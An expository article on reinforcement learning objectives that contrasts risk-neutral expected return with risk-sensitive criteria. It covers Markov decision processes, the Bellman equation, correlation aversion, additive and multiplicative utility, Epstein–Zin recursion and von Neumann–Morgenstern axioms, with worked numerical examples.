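# Risk-neutral expected return and risk-sensitive objectives in reinforcement learning

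## Decision processes, returns and attitudes to risk

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by acting. When the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number called a reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. The total usually depends partly on chance, so the standard objective is to maximize the mean total reward. This objective does not depend on how widely the total varies around its mean. An agent that follows it therefore has no preference between a course of action that gives 100 every time and one that gives 200 half the time and nothing otherwise.

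Economists call an agent risk-neutral if it cares only about its expected total reward. Many people are not risk-neutral about their savings or their health, and engineers often do not want their machines to be risk-neutral either. Risk-sensitive objectives therefore take account of how the total reward spreads around its mean. Both kinds of objective use the same model of making decisions when outcomes are random.

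### Markov decision processes

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each such move, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current transition.

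Sutton and Barto (2018) cover the model in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the Markov condition is best read as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if last month's rain affects this month's crop, the state must include last month's rain.

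In one example of a decision process, a robot collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or (when the battery is low) go and recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. Each can earns a reward of 1, but if the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. The same action in the same state can therefore lead to a positive or a negative reward.

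A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the most general case the rule may consult everything that has happened so far and may pick at random. At the simple end is a policy that assigns one fixed action to each state. Running a policy in an MDP produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that actually occurs, and each trajectory has a return, the sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

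The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. It also keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process never stops. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. If every trajectory ends, γ can be 1.

The discount factor γ can determine which policy is best. In an exercise from Sutton and Barto's chapter, the agent goes left or right from a single state and comes back to it two steps later. Going left gives rewards of 1 and then 0, while going right gives 0 and then 2. The discounted return over one round is 1 for left and 2γ for right, so right is better at γ = 0.9, left is better at γ = 0, and the two are equal at γ = 0.5.

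The expected return of a policy is the mean of G over the trajectories the policy might produce. Grand-Clément notes that G, the sum inside the expectation, is itself a random variable. Its distribution has a variance, a worst case and a shape, and taking the expectation discards all of them.

### Optimal policies and rankings of policies

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and there may be several. Once the distribution over starting states is fixed, each policy's expected return is a single number, so expected return ranks all policies from best to worst, with ties.

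Sutton and Barto use a stricter comparison, in which one policy is at least as good as another only if its expected return is at least as high from every state. Two policies can then be incomparable, since each may have a higher expected return than the other from some state. Even so, every finite MDP has at least one policy that is at least as good as all the others.

Changing the reward can leave the optimal policy the same but reorder the others, which matters when an agent does not find the optimal one. Suppose that three policies have expected returns of 10, 9 and 0, and that a new reward gives them 10, 0 and 9. The first policy is still optimal, so an agent that finds it will behave as before. An agent that narrowly misses it may now settle on what used to be the worst policy. Sutton and Barto say that agents rarely learn an optimal policy in practice. They estimate that solving backgammon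 exactly, with its roughly 10²⁰ states, would have taken the fastest computers of their day thousands of years.

A transformation of the reward is harmless if it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Some harmless transformations, such as potential shaping under expected return, also preserve the ranking of all policies, but this stronger property needs a separate proof.

### The Bellman recursion

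There are far too many policies to try one by one, especially if they may depend on history. What makes the problem manageable is that returns nest. The return from now on is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Take the mean of both sides and the same relation holds for expected returns. Write v(s) for the highest expected return available from state s. Then

v(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

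where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It turns one enormous choice, of a whole policy, into many small ones. In each state the agent compares its actions by the mean of the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever it lands.

When γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. It can be found by putting any guess for v into the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, twenty-two rounds are enough to cut it to a tenth of its initial size.

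An agent that follows the solution needs no memory of how it reached the current state or of the rewards it has collected. Grand-Clément proves this by letting an arbitrary policy, which may depend on the full history, act for one step and then receive v(s′). Its expected return is an average over the actions it might choose, and an average cannot exceed its largest term, so this expected return is at most v(s). The same argument covers any number of steps, with the final value shrinking by another factor of γ each time until it no longer matters. No policy therefore beats v(s), and a policy that always takes a maximising action in the current state achieves it. The averaging argument also shows that randomising brings no gain.

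The proof uses two facts. The first is the Markov property, which means that, given the current state and action, the past does not affect the probabilities of what comes next. The second is that any amount c the agent has already collected adds the same constant to the expected return of every option, so it cannot change which option is best. This need not hold for other objectives. For example, an agent that wanted to maximize its probability of finishing with at least 10 would act differently holding 9 than holding 2, even in the same state with the same options.

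### A coin flip and three attitudes

The smallest MDP in which risk matters has one decision. The agent can take 5 for sure or a fair coin flip that pays 11 or 0. The flip has a mean of 5.5. Both outcomes lie 5.5 from the mean, so the variance is 5.5² = 30.25, while the sure 5 has a variance of zero.

The expected-return agent chooses the coin flip because its mean return, 5.5, is greater than 5. It would also give up the 5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,500, which has the same mean, and it is indifferent between the two gambles.

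The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount of money that an agent values exactly as much as the gamble. For a risk-neutral agent, the certainty equivalent of the flip is its mean, 5.5. For a risk-averse agent it is below 5.5, and for a risk-seeking agent it is above. *Expected utility theory*, an online text on behavioural economics, gives matching definitions by comparing a gamble with a sure amount equal to its mean. A risk-averse person prefers the sure amount, a risk-seeking person prefers the gamble, and a risk-neutral person is indifferent.

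A single choice does not always show whether somebody is risk-averse. Somebody who prefers the 5 has a certainty equivalent below 5 for the flip, and so is risk-averse. Somebody who prefers the flip has a certainty equivalent above 5, but could still be mildly risk-averse, for example if it is 5.2.

Many people would take a sure 5 over a coin flip between 11 and 0, and they are not making a mistake. Someone who needs 4 for the bus home will certainly get there with the 5 but will be stranded half the time with the flip, so they may decline the flip even though they know its average is higher. Expected-utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern axiomatized, allows a person to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking as long as their choices are consistent with each other. This assumes that 5, 11 and 0 are amounts of something, such as money. If they were the person's utilities,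 which already account for attitude to risk, turning down the flip would be inconsistent.

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) write that experience shows expected return is not always the most suitable criterion, because many applications need control strategies that take the variance of the return into account. In *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) call the standard objective inherently risk-neutral and possibly inadequate for high-stakes uses such as healthcare and transportation.

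### Where the uncertainty comes from

"Risk" here means the spread of the return under known odds. An agent can also be uncertain about things that are not risk in this sense. Two of the sources of uncertainty appear in the formula for a trajectory's probability. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, write this as the probability of the starting state multiplied, for each step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the environment responds with the next state.

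In the example, the coin is the environment's share of the randomness, and knowing that it is fair does not remove the spread. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. A slipping wheel is therefore randomness in the environment, even though the wheel is part of the robot.

The policy's share of the randomness comes from the agent's own random choices. Suppose the agent tosses a private coin to decide whether to take the 5 or the flip. Its return is then 5 half the time, 11 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time, with a mean of 5.25 and a variance of about 15.2. The agent could remove this source of randomness by settling on one action. There can be practical reasons to do so, apart from risk. Grand-Clément remarks that a treatment rule which sometimes picks at random would be hard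 to explain to medical staff.

The product takes the probabilities as given, so it does not account for uncertainty about the model, where the agent does not know the probabilities or they have changed since it learned them. Noorani and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a simulated cart, then tested them with poles between 0.2 and 0.8. The performance of the agent trained on expected return dropped substantially as the pole length changed. This is evidence about a changed model but provides little information about the spread of returns, since a policy could earn the same return on every training run and still fail with a longer pole. Model uncertainty and spread are different problems, but they are mathematically linked because several measures of risk equal a worst-case mean over altered probabilities. This link is one reason why Noorani and colleagues offer a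 risk-sensitive objective as a remedy.

They can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent knows only that the coin's chance of paying 11 is between 40% and 60%, and judges each option by its mean under the worst odds it considers possible. At 40% the flip has a mean of 4.4, so the agent takes the 5. It is not averse to spread, and would switch to the flip if it learned that the coin was fair. But an onlooker who saw only this one choice could not distinguish it from a risk-averse agent.

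If a designer assigns rewards of 5, 11 and 0 to these outcomes and trains an agent to maximise expected return, the objective favours the gamble, whether or not the designer intended it. A similar problem arises when someone infers rewards from behaviour by assuming that people maximise expected return. If a person takes the 5 and the reward for getting nothing is set at zero, the inference will be that this person values 11 less than twice as much as 5, when the person may have disliked the risk.

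## What maximising expected summed reward assumes

An agent that maximises the expected sum of rewards is neutral about risk in two ways. Taking the expectation makes it neutral about the spread of the total, so it prefers the coin flip for 11 or 0 to a sure 5. Adding up the rewards makes it neutral about correlation across time, so it doesn't care whether high rewards tend to occur together or to be offset by low ones. The second kind of neutrality is easier to overlook, and a designer cannot remove it by rescoring individual steps.

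### Both or neither

Suppose an agent may receive a payment of 1 today and another tomorrow, and one fair coin flip decides both. In the "both or neither" lottery, heads brings both payments and tails brings nothing. In the "exactly one" lottery, heads brings today's payment and tails brings tomorrow's. In both lotteries, each payment has a probability of one half, so the expected return is 1. But the total is 2 or 0 under "both or neither" and always 1 under "exactly one".

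*Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) uses lotteries of this shape to define three attitudes. Somebody who is indifferent between them, whatever the amounts, is correlation neutral. Somebody who prefers "exactly one" is correlation averse, and somebody with the opposite preference is correlation seeking. Both aversion and seeking can be sensible. A household that lives off two harvests would rather lose exactly one than run an even chance of losing both. A traveller who needs two connecting trains would rather that both ran or neither did, because one train alone won't get them to their destination.

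If the payments are themselves the rewards, correlation neutrality is just a case of neutrality about spread, since the lotteries differ only in the variance of the total (1 against 0). The two attitudes come apart when rewards are scores that a designer assigns to outcomes such as harvests or sums of money. The designer can then make the agent averse to spread within a step, for example by scoring each payment by its square root. No choice of scores makes it averse to correlation. Let s₁ and s₂ be any scores for today's and tomorrow's payments. The expected sums are

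both or neither: ½[s₁(1) + s₂(1)] + ½[s₁(0) + s₂(0)]

exactly one: ½[s₁(1) + s₂(0)] + ½[s₁(0) + s₂(1)]

These are the same four terms in a different order. Discounting does not help, because it only multiplies s₂ by γ. A reward that depends only on this year's harvest therefore cannot express the household's preference unless the designer adds last year's harvest to the state.

### Additive independence

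The implication also runs the other way: a correlation-neutral agent must have a utility that is a sum. Write u(a, b) for the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility of receiving a today and b tomorrow, the function whose expectation ranks lotteries. If the agent is indifferent between an even chance of (a, b) or (0, 0) and an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, b), then

u(a, b) + u(0, 0) = u(a, 0) + u(0, b)

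The zero point of a vNM utility is arbitrary, so we can set u(0, 0) = 0. The equation then becomes u(a, b) = u(a, 0) + u(0, b), a score for today plus a score for tomorrow.

This argument comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which studies choices whose outcomes have several parts, such as the cost and safety of an airport. Peter Fishburn did much of the early work, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* is a standard account. In this field the condition is called additive independence, and it holds when the ranking of lotteries depends only on the probabilities for each part taken separately, not on which parts occur together. Payments at different dates also count as parts of an outcome.

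In *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, Richard (1975) defined a type of risk aversion that exists only when outcomes have several parts, and showed that additive utilities lack it. If a is the amount received today and b the amount received tomorrow, a smooth utility u shows this aversion when the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂a∂b is negative. An extra unit tomorrow is then worth less to someone who received more today, which is called correlation aversion. For an additive utility, the cross-derivative is always zero. An agent that maximises expected summed reward is therefore multivariate risk neutral in this sense, even if the reward at each step is a steeply concave function of that step's outcome.

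In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) prove a counterpart for reinforcement learning without discounting. An agent whose preferences fit a summed Markov reward is indifferent about which of two opening transitions goes with which of two equally likely continuations of a trajectory. This result is part of a set of axioms for Markov reward, which a later section covers.

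### A weaker condition that allows an exponential

Additive independence is a strong demand. A milder one is that the agent's preferences between gambles on tomorrow's payment should not depend on how much it received today, and the reverse. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, calls one part of an outcome utility independent of the rest if the ranking of lotteries over that part is the same at every fixed level of the rest. Since two vNM utilities that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in zero point and scale, this forces the form

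u(a, b) = f(b) + g(b) · u(a, 0), with g(b) positive.

Tomorrow's payment b may shift the utility of today's payment and may also scale it by a positive factor g(b). Additive independence would require g(b) = 1 for every b.

Now suppose that the independence is mutual. Keep u(0, 0) = 0 and write u₁(a) for u(a, 0) and u₂(b) for u(0, b). Then u(a, b) equals u₂(b) + g(b)u₁(a), and it also equals u₁(a) + h(a)u₂(b) for some function h. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

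[g(b) − 1] / u₂(b) = [h(a) − 1] / u₁(a)

wherever the denominators are not zero. The left side depends only on b and the right side only on a, so both must equal some constant k. Therefore

u(a, b) = u₁(a) + u₂(b) + k·u₁(a)·u₂(b)

The utility has only two possible forms. If k is 0, it is additive. Otherwise it is multiplicative, and 1 + ku is the product of 1 + ku₁ and 1 + ku₂. A product of positive numbers is the exponential of the sum of their logarithms, so a multiplicative utility is an exponential of a sum of step scores.

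In the "both or neither" lottery, the term with k appears only when both payments arrive. A negative k lowers the value of that outcome and makes the agent correlation averse, while a positive k makes it correlation seeking. This agrees with Richard's finding that, of the separable forms he studied, only the "negative multiplicative" one is multivariate risk averse in his sense.

Suppose utility is u = 1 − 2^(−T), where T is the total of the payments. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 then have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so "both or neither" has expected utility 0.375 and "exactly one" has 0.5. If the agent already holds 10, every difference in utility shrinks by a factor of 2¹⁰, so its choices between further gambles don't change.

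Under most concave utilities of the total reward, an agent's choices depend on the reward it has already collected. Suppose the utility of a total T is √T, and the agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a fair coin flip for 2.5 or nothing. An agent that has collected 0 takes the sure reward, because its utility is 1 and the coin flip's expected utility is about 0.79. An agent that has collected 10 takes the coin flip, because the sure reward gives √11, about 3.317, and the coin flip gives the average of √12.5 and √10, about 3.349. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, give this dependence on past reward as the intuition for why Markov rewards cannot express risk aversion over the total. A later section covers exponential utility, which avoids this dependence.

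The exponential utility 1 − 2^(−T) stays below 1 however large the total T becomes, while a total of −1 has utility −1. An agent with this utility and a current total of 0 will therefore refuse a fair coin flip that could lose it 1, no matter how big the prize for winning. Choosing different step scores does not get around the bound. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, showed that if the utility is unbounded both above and below, then either the additive form holds or preferences over some part of the outcome reverse. This is because, in the formula above, the multiplier on u₁ is 1 + ku₂(b), and if u₂ has no limit in either direction, some b makes the multiplier negative. At that b the agent would prefer to receive less today.

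With more than two parts, a designer has more conditions to check. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) gives a set with no more conditions than there are parts. Each condition involves only trade-offs between two parts or lotteries over a single part. Keeney thought decision makers could reasonably judge such conditions for themselves.

The standard versions of these theorems assume that any value of one part of an outcome can occur with any value of another. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that trajectories violate this assumption because many sequences of transitions are impossible, and it uses stronger axioms for that reason. For example, a robot cannot leave a room that it never entered. *Decomposition of utility functions on subsets of product sets* proves that the additive-or-multiplicative theorem needs two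 further conditions when some combinations are missing.

### Curving each reward is different from curving the total

A designer who wants a cautious agent might take the square root of every reward and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This works on the coin flip. The sure 5 becomes 2.24 and the flip has an expected value of half of √11, or 1.66, so the agent takes the 5.

When there is more than one step, taking the square root of each reward makes the agent prefer rewards spread evenly over time. Two payments of 5 score 2√5 ≈ 4.47, while one payment of 10 and one of nothing score √10 ≈ 3.16, even though the totals are equal and no chance is involved. The agent would even accept two payments of 2.5, half the total, in place of the single 10. An agent with utility √T, where T is the total reward, is indifferent between the two streams that total 10, because it takes the square root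 only of the total.

Taking the square root of each step's reward can also fail to produce any caution. Suppose the environment gives reward one unit at a time, so that the sure 5 arrives as five rewards of 1 and a winning flip arrives as eleven. The square root of 1 is 1, so the sure option scores 5, the flip scores 5.5 on average, and the agent gambles as it would with the original reward. Its attitude to risk thus depends on how the environment divides the reward across steps. With √T, the division makes no difference, and the agent takes the 5 either way. Reward clipping, a common technique in deep reinforcement learning that caps the size of each reward, also changes individual steps and can likewise alter choices that involve no randomness.

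People appear to have both kinds of curvature. Andersen and colleagues model a person's utility for payments x and y at two dates as

E[(D₁u(x) + D₂u(y))^(1−η) / (1 − η)], with u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r)

Here D₁ and D₂ are discount factors, r is the curvature applied to each payment, and η is the curvature applied to the discounted sum. Setting η to 0 gives the ordinary additive model. In the autumn of 2009 they gave 413 Danish adults three sets of choices: gambles paid on one date, sure amounts at different dates, and gambles over pairs of dates. They needed all three sets to separate r, η and the discount rate.

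They estimated r at 0.35 and η at 0.32, so the subjects were on average correlation averse. In one pair of prizes, a fair coin decided between 3,850 kroner at both dates and 100 kroner at both. The model implies that the typical subject would give up 1,522 kroner of the mean total of 3,950 to avoid the gamble, and that 612 of the 1,522 came from correlation aversion. The additive model, which fixes η at 0, fitted the choices significantly worse. It also distorted the other parameters, which absorbed the missing correlation aversion. The estimate of r rose to 0.55, and the yearly discount rate fell from 11.4% to 7.7%.

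The experiment measured attitudes to money rather than consumption. A subject who can borrow and save has less reason to care when a payment arrives, so Andersen and colleagues had to assume that their subjects did not use outside markets to do this. Their estimate of η also depends on the formula they used. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, avoided this by using a method that assumes no particular model, and they also found that subjects were correlation averse on average.

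### Separating risk aversion from a taste for smoothness

The square-root agent's risk aversion and its taste for smoothness come from the same curve, so a designer who adjusts one adjusts the other. Economists met this problem in models of saving. They measure the taste for smoothness by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is how readily somebody moves consumption to a date when it is cheaper. In an additive model, this elasticity is exactly the inverse of the coefficient of risk aversion. Households seem reluctant to shift consumption, which implies a low elasticity, so the additive model implies what Andersen and colleagues call absurdly high risk aversion. In *The Role of Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution in Dynamic Consumption Portfolio*, Bhamra and Uppal study investors whose risk aversion and elasticity are separate.

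The separation goes back to David Kreps and Evan Porteus, who in 1978 proposed evaluating the future one step at a time and allowing curvature at each step. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin gave the idea its best-known form in 1989, and Philippe Weil published a closely related one in 1990. Let c be today's payment, V today's value and V′ tomorrow's value, which may be random. The recursion is

m = (E[V′^(1−κ)])^(1/(1−κ))

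V = [(1 − γ)·c^(1−ρ) + γ·m^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ))

The agent first replaces tomorrow's uncertain value with its certainty equivalent m, using only the risk-aversion parameter κ. It then combines m with today's payment using only ρ, the inverse of the elasticity of substitution. Both parameters can be any non-negative number except 1, where logarithms replace the powers.

If κ equals ρ, raising both sides of the second line to the power 1 − ρ gives V^(1−ρ) = (1 − γ)c^(1−ρ) + γE[V′^(1−ρ)]. This is the ordinary recursion for an expected discounted sum, with c^(1−ρ) as the reward when ρ is below 1. Standard reinforcement learning on raw payments sets both κ and ρ to 0, and taking the square root of each payment as the reward sets both to ½.

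The table shows how each of four agents values three two-day streams. Here γ = ½, so the days have equal weight, and the value of the last day is its payment.

| Agent | 5, then 5 | 10, then 0 | 5, then a fair coin for 10 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0, κ = 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| ρ = ½, κ = ½ | 5 | 2.5 | 3.64 |
| ρ = ½, κ = 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| ρ = 0, κ = ½ | 5 | 5 | 3.75 |

The agent in the third row dislikes unevenness but is indifferent to the coin. No additive reward on the payments could produce the preferences of the agent in the last row, which dislikes the coin but is indifferent to unevenness.

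The last agent is also correlation averse. Before the coin that settles the payments of 1 is tossed, "both or neither" offers it a value of 1 or 0, with a certainty equivalent of 0.25, whereas "exactly one" gives it a value of 0.5 however the coin lands. For the square-root agent, with ρ and κ both at ½, both lotteries are worth 0.25, so it is correlation neutral, as the additive algebra implies.

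In this recursion the agent takes a certainty equivalent at every step, so its treatment of risk is nested. The η of Andersen and colleagues is static, because it applies curvature once to the whole discounted sum. Nesting is practical because V counts only rewards from today onward, so the agent needs no record of what it has already received. But it also makes the agent care about when it learns things, even if it can't act on the information.

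Suppose the same agent, with ρ = 0 and κ = ½, will receive 8 tomorrow and either 10 or nothing the day after, depending on a fair coin. If the coin is tossed tomorrow, tomorrow's value will be 9 or 4, with a certainty equivalent of (½·3 + ½·2)² = 6.25. If it is tossed the day after, the agent first reduces the last payment to its certainty equivalent of 2.5, and tomorrow's value is ½·8 + ½·2.5 = 5.25. The payments and their probabilities are identical, yet the agent would give up some reward to have the coin tossed early. When κ is below ρ, it would do the same to have the coin tossed late, and it is indifferent only when κ = ρ, the additive case. Economists tend to find a demand for useless information puzzling, and many consider it a drawback of separating the two tastes.

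## Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and its curvature

A utility function such as √T determines how much an agent will give up for safety. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such a function from an agent's choices between gambles. They proved that, if the choices meet a few conditions, the agent acts as if it maximised the function's expected value. An agent's vNM utility therefore already includes its attitude to risk, which is easy to forget when working with rewards.

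### The axioms

A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery with only one outcome. Write A ≽ B if the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, and pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that leads to A with probability p and otherwise to C. The four axioms apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
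- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every p above 0.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

The completeness axiom allows an agent to be indifferent between two options but requires it to be able to compare them. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, reports that the game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, partly because it covers choices that nobody will ever face. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, add that a designer who writes a reward function has to treat all goods as comparable, even happiness and justice.

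Transitivity is easier to defend, because an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap around the cycle and can lose money indefinitely.

Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs every gain. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for £10, but they accept a small one when they cross a road to pick up a £10 note. Some designers do want to treat an outcome as infinitely bad, though. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies preferences without continuity, where utility becomes a list of numbers that the agent compares in order, like letters in dictionary order. If safety comes first in the list, a robot would accept any loss of output for the slightest gain in safety.

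Under the independence axiom, whatever two lotteries have in common should not affect the choice between them. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a flip of the same coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Most objections to the theory are to this axiom.

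The notation also relies on an unstated assumption, which Stefánsson lists as a separate axiom. A lottery whose prizes are further lotteries counts as equal to the single lottery with the same overall odds. The agent therefore gets no pleasure or anxiety from the extra round of gambling.

### How choices fix the numbers

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u such that A ≽ B exactly when the expectation of u is at least as high under A as under B. The idea of the proof is to give a method for measuring u.

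The coin-flip example has outcomes 0, 5 and 11. We assign the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. To find the utility of 5, we offer the agent a choice between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 11 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and adjust p until the agent is indifferent. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. If it is 60%, then u(5) = 0.6.

The agent in the first section tossed a private coin to decide between the sure 5 and the flip, so it received 5 half the time and 11 a quarter of the time. By independence, we can replace the 5 with the 60% chance of 11 that the agent likes equally. The whole lottery then becomes a chance of 11 equal to ½ × 0.6 + ¼ = 0.55, which is also its expected utility. Any lottery over these outcomes reduces to a chance of 11 in this way, and the agent prefers a higher chance. It therefore ranks the sure 5 first at 0.6, the private coin second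 at 0.55 and the flip last at 0.5.

A risk-neutral agent would have been indifferent at p = 5/11, or about 45%, and would have ranked the three the other way round.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. Any function a·u + b with a above 0 ranks all lotteries as u does, because its expectation is a times the expectation of u, plus b. No other function does, so u is called "unique up to positive affine change". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero and their unit but describe the same heat. Calling one outcome twice as good as another is meaningless, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, but we can say that for this agent the utility of 5 lies 60% of the way from the utility of 0 to the utility of 11.

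Changing the function's curvature, however, changes the preferences it represents. Squaring the utilities 0, 0.6 and 1 gives 0, 0.36 and 1. The sure outcomes keep the same order, but the flip is still worth 0.5 and now beats the sure 5.

### Curvature as an attitude to risk

A function is concave if its graph bends downwards, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Jensen's inequality states that, for any concave u and any random amount X,

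E[u(X)] ≤ u(E[X])

For a fair flip between two amounts, the left side is the midpoint of the straight line between two points on the graph, and the right side is the point on the graph directly above it. Under a concave utility, the certainty equivalent is therefore at most the mean. A convex utility, which bends upwards, reverses the inequality and makes the agent risk-seeking. A utility function can also be convex over some amounts and concave over others. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used such a function in 1948 to explain why people who insure their houses also gamble.

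It would be natural to measure risk aversion by the second derivative u″, but doubling u doubles u″ without changing any preference. In the 1960s Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt independently proposed dividing by the slope, which cancels the arbitrary unit:

A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x)

The Arrow–Pratt measure, A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x), is roughly twice the price per unit of variance that an agent will pay to avoid a small gamble. Suppose an agent with wealth x would pay at most π to avoid a small gamble ε with mean zero and variance σ². Then u(x − π) = E[u(x + ε)]. Expanding both sides around x gives u − πu′ ≈ u + ½σ²u″, so π ≈ ½σ²A(x).

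Economists mostly use two families of utility functions, each of which holds a version of this measure constant. Under constant absolute risk aversion, A(x) equals a constant λ at every level of wealth, and u(x) = −exp(−λx), up to an affine transformation. Under constant relative risk aversion, x·A(x) equals a constant κ, and u(x) = x^(1−κ)/(1 − κ), or log x when κ = 1. The square root belongs to this second family, with κ = ½.

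For the flip between 11 and 0, an agent with utility √x has an expected utility of √11/2 and so a certainty equivalent of (√11/2)² = 2.75. An agent with utility −exp(−λx) and λ = 0.1 has a certainty equivalent of −10·log[½(1 + e^(−1.1))] ≈ 4.06. The approximation gives 5.5 − ½ × 0.1 × 30.25 ≈ 3.99, which is close even though the gamble is not small. Both agents take the sure 5. With λ = 0.02, the second agent's certainty equivalent is about 5.20, so it takes the flip.

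The two families respond differently to wealth and to stakes. The table gives certainty equivalents, excluding the agent's existing wealth.

| Utility | Flip for 11 or 0, holding 0 | Same flip, holding 100 | Flip for 110 or 0, holding 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 2.75 | 5.43 | 27.5 |
| −exp(−0.1x) | 4.06 | 4.06 | 6.93 |

Under constant absolute risk aversion, a gamble's certainty equivalent doesn't depend on wealth, but a tenfold increase in the stakes raises it by only about 70%. Under constant relative risk aversion, multiplying both wealth and stakes by the same factor multiplies the certainty equivalent by that factor, and a rich agent is nearly risk-neutral about small gambles. This is why the square-root agent in the previous section refused a gamble when it had no wealth but accepted the same gamble when it had 10.

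### Utility over whole histories

The outcomes in the theorem need not be sums of money. Bowling and colleagues apply the theorem to histories, the full sequences of what an agent observes and does. Each history h then has a utility u(h), where u can be any function. If u is the return G, the agent is risk-neutral about the return. But u can also be √G or G², or depend on something that G does not record, such as whether the robot ever ran over somebody's foot.

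It might seem that reinforcement learning, which maximises an expected sum, cannot handle most of these. But it can, if the reward may depend on history. Write h·t for the history h followed by one more transition t, and define the reward for t as the change in utility it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the final history minus the utility of the empty history, which we can set to zero. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards therefore equals the expected utility, so it ranks policies by the original preference.

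This fixes the earlier failure, in which the environment gave reward one unit at a time and taking the square root of each reward had no effect. With u = √G, five rewards of 1 become 1, 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 and 0.24, which add up to √5. Eleven rewards of 1 likewise add up to √11, so the agent chooses the 5, as an agent with square-root utility should.

This requires memory. For √G, a running total is enough, and a designer can add it to the state. In general, the reward may depend on every detail of the past, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited resources may be unable to compute it. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and describes arbitrary functions of whole trajectories as generally intractable to optimise. A Markov reward avoids this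 problem but requires a fifth axiom, which the next section covers.

The independence axiom allows any utility function of the return, however risk-averse, so Abel and colleagues are too broad when they write that it rejects risk-sensitive objectives. It does exclude criteria that are not the expectation of any utility function, such as CVaR, as well as a well-known pattern of human choices.

### The argument that aversion to risk in utility is confused

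Suppose someone has an accurate vNM utility function but wants a little extra caution, and so prefers a sure utility of 0.6 to a gamble with an expected utility of 0.6. Many economists would answer that this person has misunderstood their own utility function. They assume that the person's preferences satisfy the axioms and that u is only the function whose expectation represents those preferences. On these assumptions, a sure outcome has a utility of 0.6 only because the person is indifferent between it and a 60% chance of the best outcome (with the worst otherwise), so preferring it to that gamble contradicts the measurement. Any extra caution should already have given the sure outcome a higher utility when u was measured.

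Given the premises, the conclusion follows. Critics therefore have to reject one of the premises, and both have had serious opponents.

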